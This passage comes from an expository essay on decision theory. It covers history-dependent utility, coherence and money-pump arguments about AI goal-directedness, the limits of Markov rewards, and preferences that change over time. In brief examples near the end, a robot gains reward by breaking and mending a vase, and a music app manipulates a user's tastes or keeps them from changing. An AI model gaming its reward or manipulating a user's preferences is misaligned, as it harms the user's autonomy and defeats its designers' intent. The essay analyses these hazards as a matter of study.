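Kahneman and colleagues explain this by a pattern they had found before, in which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments and largely ignore its length. In an earlier experiment, people rated how bad an unpleasant episode had been for someone else, given that person's discomfort every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the second series only adds five more minutes of discomfort to the first. The second series has a higher total, 19 against 15, but the average of its peak and its end is (8 + 4)/2 = 6, while for the first it is (8 + 8)/2 =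 8.

The cold-water results fit this pattern. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points on the dial at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it. The 11 who felt little or no relief split almost evenly.

We could easily write a utility function that fits the majority by scoring each episode as minus the average of its peak and final pain, which ranks the long trial higher. A nurse who used that function as a guide to what patients want would leave them in mild pain for longer at the end of a procedure so that it ended gently.

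The students' answers suggest that they would not thank her. Most said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst. On average they knew that it had lasted longer, but this hardly affected their choice. One student who compared the times muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone who had just finished 60 seconds at 14 °C would turn down a dry towel in favour of 30 more seconds in slowly warming water. They call the choice a mistake and reject the idea that the students were knowingly accepting more pain for a better memory. A patient who did say that she would accept the extra minutes for a gentler memory would have a different preference, which the model should include.

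Wanting things to improve is not always an error, though. Ariely and Loewenstein list experiments in which people prefer improving sequences of many kinds, including payments, holidays and time spent in queues. Suppose a worker can choose between rising and falling wages with the same five-year total. The falling wages are worth slightly more because money paid earlier can earn interest. A worker who knows this and still wants rising wages, because she likes to feel that she is making progress, isn't misremembering anything. She is only changing the order of the payments, whereas the students accepted an additional unpleasant experience.

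### Mugs and chocolate

In a famous 1989 experiment on order-dependent choice, the economist Jack Knetsch gave each student in one group a coffee mug and offered to exchange it for a chocolate bar. He gave a second group the chocolate and offered to exchange it for the mug. About nine in ten students in each group kept what they had. A third group started with neither item and chose between them, and its members split almost evenly.

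Since the groups were otherwise alike, about half of each should have wanted to trade. If the outcomes are just "mug" and "chocolate", many of the mug owners must have had *u*(mug) > *u*(chocolate) only because they started with the mug. Knetsch compared groups and did not observe any individual student reversing a choice, but the difference between the groups is far too large to be explained by chance differences in taste.

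The usual explanation for this reluctance to trade is prospect theory, which holds that people judge options as gains or losses from a starting point and weigh losses more heavily. Giving up a mug therefore hurts more than getting one pleases. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, suspected that the experimental procedure caused the reluctance. A student who receives a mug from the experimenter may infer that it is the better item, or feel that returning a gift would be rude. When Plott and Zeiler changed the procedure to remove such cues, the reluctance disappeared, and when they restored the usual procedure, it returned.

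If they are right, Knetsch's students made different kinds of choices. Some had come to believe that the mug was the better item, and like the diner who gives up oysters, they can have a fixed utility function and new beliefs. Others didn't want to be rude. They had a preference about the path, because they would happily have taken the chocolate if nobody had given them the mug. Many people would defend that kind of politeness on reflection. It is harder to defend the choice of a student who simply clung to the mug, especially if she would have clung to the chocolate just as firmly. Most people in her position would probably be glad of a second chance to pick.

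Owning something may still give a person a reason to keep it. The students had owned their mugs for only a few minutes. A student who had used her mug at breakfast for ten years might refuse to trade it for a new one of the same make, even though she knew the coffee would taste the same.

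## Utility functions over whole histories

Someone who refuses to swap a mug she has used for ten years for an identical new one treats the two mugs as different outcomes. The standard repair to expected utility theory is to count the whole history as the outcome wherever the path matters, and to assign each history a utility without changing the axioms. This repair can handle nearly all the cases discussed so far, but also some that it shouldn't.

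### One treat and two children

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother with a single treat that she can't divide. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter Abigail and giving it to her son Benjamin, but she would rather toss a fair coin to decide than choose either child herself.

As with Ann, Bob and the kidney, no utility function fits her preference if the only outcomes are who gets the treat. If a treat for either child is worth 10, the toss is also worth 10, but she prefers the toss, so it would have to be worth more.

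The list of outcomes can also include how the child got the treat. An outcome gets 10 if the mother simply hands the treat to either child, and 12 if a child gets it after a fair toss. The toss is then worth more than handing the treat over, so an ordinary utility function fits her preferences.

The extra 2 need not be arbitrary. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that a chance of a good is valuable in itself, and that an even chance is worth more than half as much as the good. If getting a treat for sure is worth 10 to a child and an even chance of it is worth 6, a coin toss gives the two children 6 + 6 = 12 in total, while giving the treat to one of them outright gives 10 + 0 = 10. The mother then prefers the toss because it spreads the chances evenly.

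Sen states this fix more generally. A *culmination outcome* is only what results from a choice, while a *comprehensive outcome* also includes how the choice came about and who made it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself. If the outcome is just "I sit in the best chair", she seems to both want it and not want it. If "the host seats me there" and "I grab it" are separate outcomes, she can rank sitting in a plain chair between them.

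But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that the mother can rank every lottery over the listed outcomes, including one in which "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" is certain. Nobody can offer her that lottery, because a toss that Abigail is certain to win isn't fair. Any real fair toss gives each child an equal chance, so we can learn only the average of the two outcomes' utilities from the mother's choices. Utilities of 12 and 12 fit those choices no better than 14 and 10. We could distinguish between them only by asking her about options that nobody could arrange.

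### Whether to toss again

Machina then considers what happens after the mother tosses the coin. It lands heads, so Abigail should get the treat, but Benjamin objects. He argues that his mother should toss the coin again, because she still has it and has just said that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat.

If the outcomes are only who gets the treat, Benjamin has a point, because the mother has the same options ahead of her as before. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, built a general theory on the premise behind his objection. He represents a decision as a tree, with points where the person chooses, points where chance decides, and a consequence at the tip of every branch. A behaviour rule states which choices are acceptable at each point. Hammond requires three things of it:

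- The rule covers every possible finite tree.
- The acceptable choices at a given point stay the same if we cut off everything that came earlier and treat the rest as a new tree.
- If two trees make the same consequences available with the same probabilities, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.

Together, these conditions mean that the past can affect a choice only by changing what is still possible. Hammond proved that any rule meeting all three conditions ranks options completely and transitively, and satisfies independence. If it is also true that small changes in the probabilities never make an acceptable choice suddenly unacceptable, the rule maximises expected utility.

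Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, calls the second condition almost tautological, since someone who has reached a point in the tree faces only what lies ahead. The mother violates this condition if outcomes are described only by who gets the treat. After the coin lands heads, she gives the treat to Abigail, but she would toss the coin if she faced the same options in a new tree.

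*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports Machina's reply that this argument is circular. Hammond's rule that the past doesn't count is independence applied after the coin has landed, so a person who rejects independence has no reason to accept the rule. The mother can tell Benjamin that he has had his chance, and that it still counts even though he lost.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a related reply to the charge that people like the mother, who wanted a fair toss and got one, end up badly off by their own standards. If someone values a prospect in its own right, and not only for what it may lead to, her behaviour over time can't show that she is irrational.

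Bradley and Stefánsson explain that the mother should stop after one toss because a second would undo the fairness of the first. If she tosses again whenever Abigail wins the first toss, Benjamin gets the treat if the first toss lands tails (probability ½) or if it lands heads and Abigail loses the second (probability ¼). His overall chance is then ¾ and Abigail's is ¼. This explanation assumes that the mother would not have tossed again on tails. If she would have granted Abigail a second toss too, the overall chances would still be equal. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention that the treat belongs to Abigail once she has won it, which is a reason to stop even in this case.

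They also consider a harder problem. Suppose the mother can give the whole treat to another daughter, Rose, or toss a coin between Abigail and Benjamin, in which case the winner's treat will be missing a bite. If she cares enough about spreading chances, she prefers the toss. But once the coin has landed, say for Abigail, a mother who only looks ahead would rather give Rose a whole treat than give Abigail a bitten one, so she will give it to Rose. If she foresees this, she won't bother to toss.

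Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the toss gave Abigail and Benjamin something of value, which their mother would destroy by going back on it. Whether she breaks Hammond's rules by keeping to the plan depends on how we describe the consequences. If only the treat counts, she breaks them, because she is letting the past guide her. If the chances she gave the children are part of the consequence, she follows them, at least formally.

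Hammond would accept the richer description. In his trees, the consequence at each tip already includes everything ethically relevant that happened along the branch, so it would include an earlier resolution, and whether the person kept it, if these matter. Grilo (2026) published a summary of the 1988 argument in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. An AI model wrote the summary, and Hammond approved it. According to the summary, anything that ought to affect a decision, such as regret or the decision process itself, has to go into the consequences. So Hammond and Machina can agree about what the mother should do and disagree only about where to record her reason.

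Sen argued that even when consequences are defined as broadly as possible, judging acts by their consequences can still differ from judging them by duties that take consequences into account. Hammond replied that broadening the consequences further can remove any such difference. He admitted that this makes consequentialism a tautology, which gains meaning only when someone specifies what the consequences are, and said he would rather debate what they should include.

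### A utility function for any behaviour

A utility function over histories can fit anything an agent does if we put no restrictions on the function. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah used this fact against a common argument about AI. According to this argument, an agent without consistent utilities follows a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. It concludes that a capable AI, which would avoid such strategies, must maximise a utility function and will therefore pursue goals.

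The proof that any behaviour fits takes a few lines. Let π be any policy. Define a history utility *U* as follows:

- *U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π gives for the situation the agent was in at the time.
- *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π produces only histories with *U* = 1, however the chance events turn out, so its expected utility is 1. Because *U* never exceeds 1, π maximises expected utility. A policy that departs from π with probability *p* has expected utility 1 − *p*, so π is strictly better than any policy with a positive probability of departing from it.

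Any policy, however silly, maximises some utility function over whole histories. One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches constantly, which maximises a function that gives its highest value, 1, to a lifetime of twitching. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that whatever history of behaviour we observe, the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

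The axioms still rule out some preferences. A person could claim to prefer an even lottery over two complete histories to either history for certain, and no utility function over those histories would fit. But if somebody offered her the lottery, the offer and her choice would become part of the history, and we could assign new utilities to the longer histories. Her choices can therefore never refute the claim that she maximises some utility function over histories, although her stated preferences might.

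This makes the repair too permissive as a model of people. A utility function over histories can make the cold-water students' choice of the longer trial look perfectly rational, even though most of them had misremembered that trial. So we can't tell from a good fit whether a choice expresses a value or a mistake.

A utility function over whole histories is also little help in predicting the next choice. Suppose we have watched the mother toss a coin for a treat, and tomorrow the children will quarrel over the front seat of the car. The histories that end in the front seat are new, and this approach gives us no way to infer their utilities from the ones we already have. The number of utilities to learn also grows very quickly with the length of the history. A utility function over ten end states needs only ten numbers, but there are 10²⁰ ways to pass through ten states in twenty steps, and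 each needs its own number.

### The customer and the waiter

The restaurant customer who kept paying to swap pizzas comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). *Consequentialism & corrigibility* points out that Yudkowsky tacitly assumes that the customer's choices reflect which pizza he wants to end up eating.

Suppose instead that the customer enjoys making the waiter run, and that each trip gives him pleasure worth 2 cents. After *n* swaps at a cent each, his utility is 2*n* − *n* = *n* cents, so a hundred swaps leave him better off by the equivalent of a dollar.

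We could test which kind of customer he is. If he valued each trip at two cents, he would stop when the restaurant raised the price to three cents a swap. He would also lose interest if a machine delivered the pizzas. But if he kept swapping, a determined defender could claim that he enjoys the machine's noise, and some utility function over histories would fit that too. Showing him the bill might be a quicker test. If he regrets the swaps and wishes someone had stopped him, he was making a mistake by his own standards. He probably wasn't if he sees the total and happily orders another swap.

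### Broome's requirement of indifference

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome accepts that outcomes may include more than the end state, but he holds that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If they don't, rationality requires us to be indifferent between them.

Broome's example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home, so his preferences form a cycle.

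Maurice can avoid the circle by counting staying at home as two different outcomes. He says that staying at home is merely restful if he has turned down Rome, but cowardly if he has turned down the mountains. He then ranks the restful stay first, Rome second, the mountains third and the cowardly stay last. Broome would allow this if the appearance of cowardice gives Maurice a rational ground for preferring one stay to the other. If it doesn't, Maurice must be indifferent between the two stays, and his preferences really are intransitive.

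This restriction makes it possible to violate transitivity again. A customer can't excuse his swaps by claiming that a pizza served at an even-numbered minute is a different outcome, because nobody has reason to care about that. But the restriction assumes that what people want can be irrational, as well as how they pursue it, which philosophers in the tradition of David Hume deny. People who accept the restriction may still disagree about cases, such as whether the customer who torments the waiter is irrational as well as cruel. Someone who agrees with Parfit about survival might hold that Ruth ought to be indifferent to a painless night with the machine, while Ruth thinks her reasons are excellent. They would have to settle that dispute before they could say whether she violates the theory.

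### Preferring simple functions

We could also prefer simpler utility functions among those that fit, which avoids judging anyone's reasons. A chess program's behaviour covers more positions than anyone could list, but "a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0" is a much shorter description that lets us predict many of the program's moves. To write down the 1-or-0 function from the proof, we have to write down the whole policy, so it is never much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.

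A utility function is therefore useful to the extent that it shortens the description of an agent's behaviour. "The robot always twitches" is already short, and adding that the robot values twitching does not shorten it. At the other extreme, some policies have no short description. A table of unrelated actions for every possible run of 80 observations, with ten possibilities each time, would need 10⁸⁰ rows, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, so no physical agent could store it.

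With a rule of this kind, a model of someone's preferences can make predictions that turn out wrong. The rule still allows for a customer who enjoys tormenting waiters, since "2 cents a trip, minus the price" is very simple, but it counts against ever more elaborate explanations of his swaps. It assumes an agreed vocabulary, however, because a function that is short in one language can be long in another. It also assumes that human preferences are fairly simple. End-state functions are usually simpler than history utilities, so a modeller who gives simplicity too much weight will conclude that the runner wants a medal in the hall, and treat her refusal to buy one as noise.

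### What coherence arguments prove

Shah's result started a long debate about coherence arguments, according to which an agent without consistent preferences will do badly by its own standards. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his reasoning to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at goals. The post accepts that the conclusion follows, but argues that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

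Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with him. The pizza customer helps explain how coherence could push an agent towards goals without logically requiring them. Suppose the customer does care about pizza and notices that he has spent a dollar for nothing. He could become consistent by learning to enjoy the waiter's exercise, but he will almost certainly decide which pizza he prefers instead. An agent that already has some goals will tend to correct its inconsistencies in ways that serve them. This is plausible for people, but it assumes that the agent already wants something about the world, so it can't show that the twitching robot will ever acquire a goal.

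In June 2024 a member of the forum LessWrong asked the question directly in a post titled *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* Another post that summer was titled *Money Pump Arguments assume Memoryless Agents. Isn't this Unrealistic?* A customer who remembers his trades can refuse to pay for any kind of pizza he has already paid to get rid of. After paying a cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, he won't pay to swap back. His preferences may still be circular, but nobody can use them to take all his money. This rule makes his choices depend on the past, which Hammond's conditions forbid if pizzas and money are the only consequences. A money pump therefore works against someone with circular preferences only if he ignores the past, and the example of the mother with the treat gave one reason not to.

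The argument continued in August 2026 in the comments on Grilo's summary of Hammond, where Anthony DiGiovanni objected that Hammond's theorem concerns how we can represent an agent's behaviour, and doesn't show that the agent ought to have complete preferences while deliberating. Grilo agreed. If a rule accepts either of two options, they count as equally good under the theorem, but an agent that found them impossible to compare and picked one arbitrarily would behave exactly the same way.

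### Limiting which features count

In August 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell showed, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, that coherence rules out some behaviour if utility depends only on the final state. For example, a robot might be able to reach any room in a house from any other in one move, but always stay where it starts. If it stays in the kitchen when it could have gone to the hall, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the hall, and the reverse must hold if it starts in the hall. The same is true of every pair of rooms, so a utility function over final states can fit this behaviour only if it values all rooms equally.

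A utility function over histories easily fits the robot's behaviour, for instance by subtracting a point for every move. That may be the right description if moving drains the battery. So limiting utility to the end state gives us a theory that rules out some behaviour, but only by assuming that nothing along the way matters, which is false for Ruth and the mother.

A modeller can choose a limit between these extremes by letting utility depend on a short list of features of the history. For the mother, the list could be who gets the treat and whether a fair toss decided it. Her choices could contradict this model. If she strictly prefers a toss on Mondays but strictly prefers to hand the treat to Abigail on Tuesdays, no function of those two features will fit. The model also applies to new cases. The front seat of the car can go to either child, with or without a toss, so we can predict that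 she will toss for that too.

The list is hard to make. Perhaps Benjamin gets a treat at his grandmother's on Tuesdays, in which case the mother is being sensible and the modeller has left something out. Unless someone asks her, the modeller will treat her good reason as an error. Some features are also hard to observe. A camera in the kitchen can record a coin toss, but not whether the mother would have kept her word if the coin had landed tails.

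Many AI researchers use a different restriction, in which each step has its own reward and the value of a history is the sum of those rewards.

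## What rewards given step by step can express

A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and the action taken in it. Designers usually state goals with such rewards in reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A history that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, with actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, has the value

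*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, can make later rewards count for less. The machine looks for the policy with the highest expected total.

Specifying rewards of this kind takes far fewer numbers than specifying an unrestricted utility function over histories. With ten states and four actions, the designer chooses only 40 rewards, however long the histories are. The rewards also apply to new histories, because these consist of steps whose rewards we already know. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising a sum of rewards, a claim known as the reward hypothesis.

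### A vase that breaks and is mended

Suppose a household robot knocks a vase off a shelf and then mends it perfectly. The vase ends up as it would have if the robot had dusted around it, so an end-state utility function gives both afternoons the same utility. A designer can still distinguish them with a Markov reward that subtracts 10 points when the robot knocks over an intact vase, so that the afternoon with the accident scores −10 and the other scores 0.

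We can treat forgotten pain in the same way. If we subtract a point for every minute of agony, an hour of it lowers Ruth's total by 60 points, and erasing her memory doesn't raise the total again. We could also subtract a point for every minute that her atoms lie in trays.

The designer must be careful when rewarding the repair. If breaking the vase loses 10 points and mending it earns 10, both afternoons score 0 again. More generally, if each step's reward is the change in some score *v* of the state and there is no discounting, the intermediate scores cancel. The total is *v*(last state) − *v*(first state), which is an end-state utility. If mending earns 10 points and breaking has no penalty, the robot does best by breaking and mending the vase all afternoon. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the same problem for a runner rewarded only for beating yesterday's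 time, whose best plan is to keep slowing down so that she can improve again.

### A promise

Markov rewards fail when the value of an action depends on something earlier that the current state doesn't record. For example, a woman promises on Monday to feed her neighbour's cat on Friday. On Friday, she can feed the cat or go to the cinema. If the state includes only the time, the cat and its empty bowl, it is the same whether or not she promised. Going to the cinema therefore gets the same reward either way, although it is wrong only if she promised.

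The woman remembers her promise, so a full description of Friday would include it. But the states in a learning system contain only what its designers put there. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and is still waiting. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) suggests that tasks whose rewards depend on history may be more common in practice than those with Markov rewards.

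The mother with one treat has a similar problem. If the reward makes tossing a coin better than handing over the treat, and the state doesn't record the toss, then tossing is still better after the coin has landed, so she would keep tossing for ever.

### Two states and two actions

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can convey with Markov rewards. One way to specify a task is to divide all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal and no unacceptable policy is. They proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express. Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

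For example, the mother drives Abigail and Benjamin to the beach and back, and only one child can sit in front at a time. The two states are the drive out and the drive home. She doesn't mind who goes first, as long as they take turns. If A and B stand for the child in front on each drive, she accepts AB and BA but not AA or BB.

Suppose some Markov reward makes both AB and BA optimal.

- Since AB is optimal, having Abigail in front is an optimal choice on the drive out. Since BA is optimal, so is having Benjamin in front.
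- By the same reasoning, either child is an optimal choice on the drive home.
- A policy that makes an optimal choice in every state is optimal.
- So AA and BB are optimal too, and the reward has failed to rule them out.

Rewarding each drive separately can't meet even the weaker requirement that both fair plans score higher than both unfair ones. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for having Abigail or Benjamin in front on the drive out, and *c* and *d* the discounted rewards for having Abigail or Benjamin in front on the drive home. The fair plans score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the unfair plans score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, but if both fair plans scored higher than both unfair ones, the fair pair would have a higher total. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor, or the way actions lead from one state to another, doesn't solve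 the problem.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a designer can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. So if the mother needs only one fair plan, she could give one point for having Abigail in front on the way out and one for having Benjamin in front on the way home. AB then scores 2, but AA and BB score 1, and BA, which is just as fair as AB, scores 0. If Benjamin climbs into the front seat before anyone can stop him, putting him there again on the way home scores higher than giving Abigail a turn. Skalse and Abate argue that the ranking of the other policies matters because learners in complex environments often don't find the best policy.

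Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Since people don't choose their goals at random, these results don't show how often Markov rewards fail to express human goals. To check a particular case, a designer can use Abel and colleagues' efficient algorithm, which finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. But the designer has to know the environment, because a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments without having one that works in both.

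Another of their counterexamples concerns an action in a state that the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same events. A preference between them is therefore about what the agent would do if it reached that state, and a utility function over events can't represent it either.

### Adding memory

The mother's problem disappears if the state records who sat in front on the way out. The drive home then becomes two states, one for each child who could have had the first turn. She can give one point for having Benjamin in front if Abigail had the first turn, one point for the reverse, and nothing otherwise. Both fair plans then score 1 and both unfair plans score 0.

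Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a general way to do this. A *reward machine* has a finite number of memory states. At each step, a labelling function identifies which events on a list have just happened. Depending on those events, the machine moves to another memory state or stays where it is, and gives a reward. The promise to feed the cat needs only two memory states:

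| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | She promises to feed the cat | Promise open | 0 |
| Promise open | She feeds the cat | No promise | 0 |
| Promise open | Friday ends and she hasn't fed the cat | No promise | −10 |

Any other event leaves the memory state unchanged and earns nothing. If the learner's state includes the memory state, the reward is Markov again, and standard learning methods work. Keeping a promise earns no points for the same reason that mending the vase should earn none: otherwise, the woman could raise her score by making promises nobody had asked for.

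Reward machines can represent sequences, conditions and loops, but they can't keep an unlimited count. To model a person who wants to return every favour she has ever received, a reward machine would need another memory state for each additional favour she might owe.

Memory also makes the problem larger. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017) builds a small machine for each rule about the past and combines their memory states with the original states in every possible way. Remembering *k* yes-or-no facts can multiply the number of states by up to 2*ᵏ*. With ten original states and twenty possible promises, there could be 10 × 2²⁰ states, or about 10.5 million. That is far fewer than the 10²⁰ histories that ten states allow in twenty steps. The learner also doesn't have to experience each state separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward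 Machines* (2026) describes an existing method that uses each observed step to update the learner's estimates for all the memory states at once.

Choosing what to remember is harder. Someone has to decide to record promises but not the colour of the neighbour's door. The algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* learn what to remember from records of which histories led to a reward. But this works only if somebody is already giving the right rewards. If nobody penalises broken promises, the records won't show that promises matter.

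Systems that learn rewards from people can fail to account for promises even when people penalise breaking them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that many such methods assume a Markov reward from the start. Suppose people rate the trip to the cinema at −10 if the woman promised to feed the cat and 0 if she didn't, and she promises on half of all Mondays. If a learner fits the average rating and its state leaves out promises, it will assign −5 to the trip every Friday. It will treat the difference between the ratings as noise, even though the raters agree completely.

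### When a Markov reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences. They start with preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function *u* over histories represents them. If the reward may depend on the whole history, no further axiom is needed, because we can set each step's reward to the change in *u* at that step. But calculating this reward may require remembering the whole past.

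For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of *u*, it requires that for every possible first step *t* there is a number γ(*t*) from 0 to 1 such that, for any two continuations *F* and *G*,

*u*(*t*, then *F*) − *u*(*t*, then *G*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*F*) − *u*(*G*)].

So an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations, even to zero, but it can't reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward represents them, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

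The promise violates the fifth axiom. Let *F* be feeding the cat, *G* going to the cinema, and *t* making the promise. Without a promise the woman prefers the cinema, so *u*(*F*) − *u*(*G*) is negative. After promising she prefers to feed the cat, so the difference on the left is positive and γ(*t*) would have to be negative. The contradiction disappears if Friday's state records the promise, because feeding the cat after promising and feeding it without having promised are then different continuations.

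Someone who violates transitivity may lose money by her own choices, but the woman who violates the fifth axiom is only keeping her word. This axiom therefore makes more sense as a test of whether the states record enough of the history than as a requirement of rationality.

Adding memory can't fix a violation of the first four axioms. Suppose a taxi firm wants the quickest trips possible while using no more than 4 units of energy on average. The fast route uses 6 units and the slow route uses 2. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, but choosing between the routes by coin toss uses 4 units on average and is quicker than always taking the slow one. So the firm prefers the coin toss to taking either route for certain. As with the kidney, no utility function over the two trips fits this preference, however much of each trip the system remembers. Bowling and colleagues show that limits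 on averages can violate both independence and continuity.

### Deriving the memory from the preferences

Instead of asking a designer to guess which facts matter, *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* derives the necessary memory from the preferences themselves. Two histories can share a memory state if they meet three conditions:

- They have reached the same physical state.
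- Followed by the same plan, they are equally good, whatever the plan is.
- They still meet these conditions after any further step that is the same for both.

A promise made on Monday must stay in memory until Friday, but Monday's weather can usually be forgotten. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a fixed number of steps, remembering only the details that still affect the preferences gives the smallest memory that allows them to be evaluated step by step.

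This can be more memory than a person needs to choose well. If she thinks an afternoon is worse because the vase broke, even after a perfect repair, the second condition permanently distinguishes the history with the breakage from the one without it. Yet the breakage may not affect what she should do next. A Markov reward subtracts the 10 points once and needs no record of them afterwards. The derivation also requires us to know how she would compare every plan after every history, which is far more than a designer could ask her.

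Other recent work tries to learn directly from long histories. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows both the reward and the next observation to depend on everything that has happened so far. Learning what to remember can still be difficult if the rewards come late. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) classifies tasks by whether the reward helps the learner recognise which steps should change its memory. In the promise example it doesn't help, which makes the task harder, because the woman earns nothing on Monday and loses 10 points only on Friday.

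*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* also assumes that people's current preferences agree with their later ones. If a person would prefer one plan to another tomorrow, whatever happens in the meantime, she must not prefer the second plan today. Ulysses, who knows that the Sirens' song will reverse his preference, violates this assumption.

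## When the path changes the preferences themselves

We need one utility function for Ulysses before he hears the Sirens' song and another for him afterwards, even if both assign numbers to whole histories. We can't settle which of the two to use by recording more of the past in the state. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that his earlier preferences would decide, and most readers agree with him because the Sirens kill sailors. The choice is harder when acting on either set of preferences wouldn't clearly lead to disaster.

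### Sour grapes and vampires

In the fable behind the title of Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used the fable to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form when they stop wanting what they can't have, without deciding to stop. Such preferences cause trouble for anyone who judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't reach them, yet by this standard fencing them off does him no harm. In the same way, a woman who grew up where no girl went to university may sincerely say that she would rather not go. A utility function can represent her preference perfectly, and a planner who relied on it would see no harm in keeping women out.

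Strictly speaking, the fox changes his belief about the grapes. If his preference had changed, he would have lost his taste for sweet things. Elster distinguished adaptation from learning partly by whether the change reverses. A villager who adapted to village life because he couldn't leave may want the city again once there is a road, but a villager who has lived in both places and prefers the village will probably stay.

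L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers people who can see such a change coming. Suppose you could become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say they love it, and that you can't understand it until you join them. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and also changes what she cares about most. Her main real-life example is having a first child. A couple who want to maximise expected utility have to assign a number to parenthood before they know what it is like, using preferences that parenthood may replace. They can ask parents, but parents, like the vampires, will answer using the preferences that the experience gave them.

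Paul suggests that the couple instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. They already have a preference about that, so a history utility can represent it, but they can't learn from the utility whether they will like what they discover.

### A year of opera

Suppose a music app can keep playing Nina the pop songs she likes, or spend a year slipping opera into her playlists. Opera bores her now, but she would love it by the end of the year. If the app sticks to pop, her tastes will stay the same.

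| Who judges | Leave her alone | Nudge her towards opera |
|---|---|---|
| Nina with her present preferences | 5 | 2 |
| Nina with the preferences she would hold after the nudging | 5 | 9 |

Judged by Nina's present preferences, the app should leave her alone, by 5 to 2. But an app that permanently serves those preferences also has a reason to keep them from changing. If a friend took Nina to the opera and she began to ask for Verdi, the app would do best by its own measure if it kept playing pop until the new taste wore off.

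If the year is judged by the preferences she has at the end, the app should nudge her, because nudging scores 9 and not nudging scores 5. But this standard also rewards the app for giving her whatever tastes are easiest to satisfy. If it could get her to love one endlessly repeated jingle and score the year at 50, it would choose the jingle over Verdi.

A designer could also let the app act only when doing so ranks higher under both sets of preferences. The app would then leave Nina alone, because the nudging ranks lower under her present preferences. It would have no incentive to manipulate her, but it could never introduce her to music she doesn't already want to hear.

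We already know all four numbers, so a scan of Nina's brain would not settle which of these rules to use.

### Preferences as part of a changing state

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of such cases. It adds the person's *cognitive state* θ to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. This state covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the machine's actions can change both the outside world and θ. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

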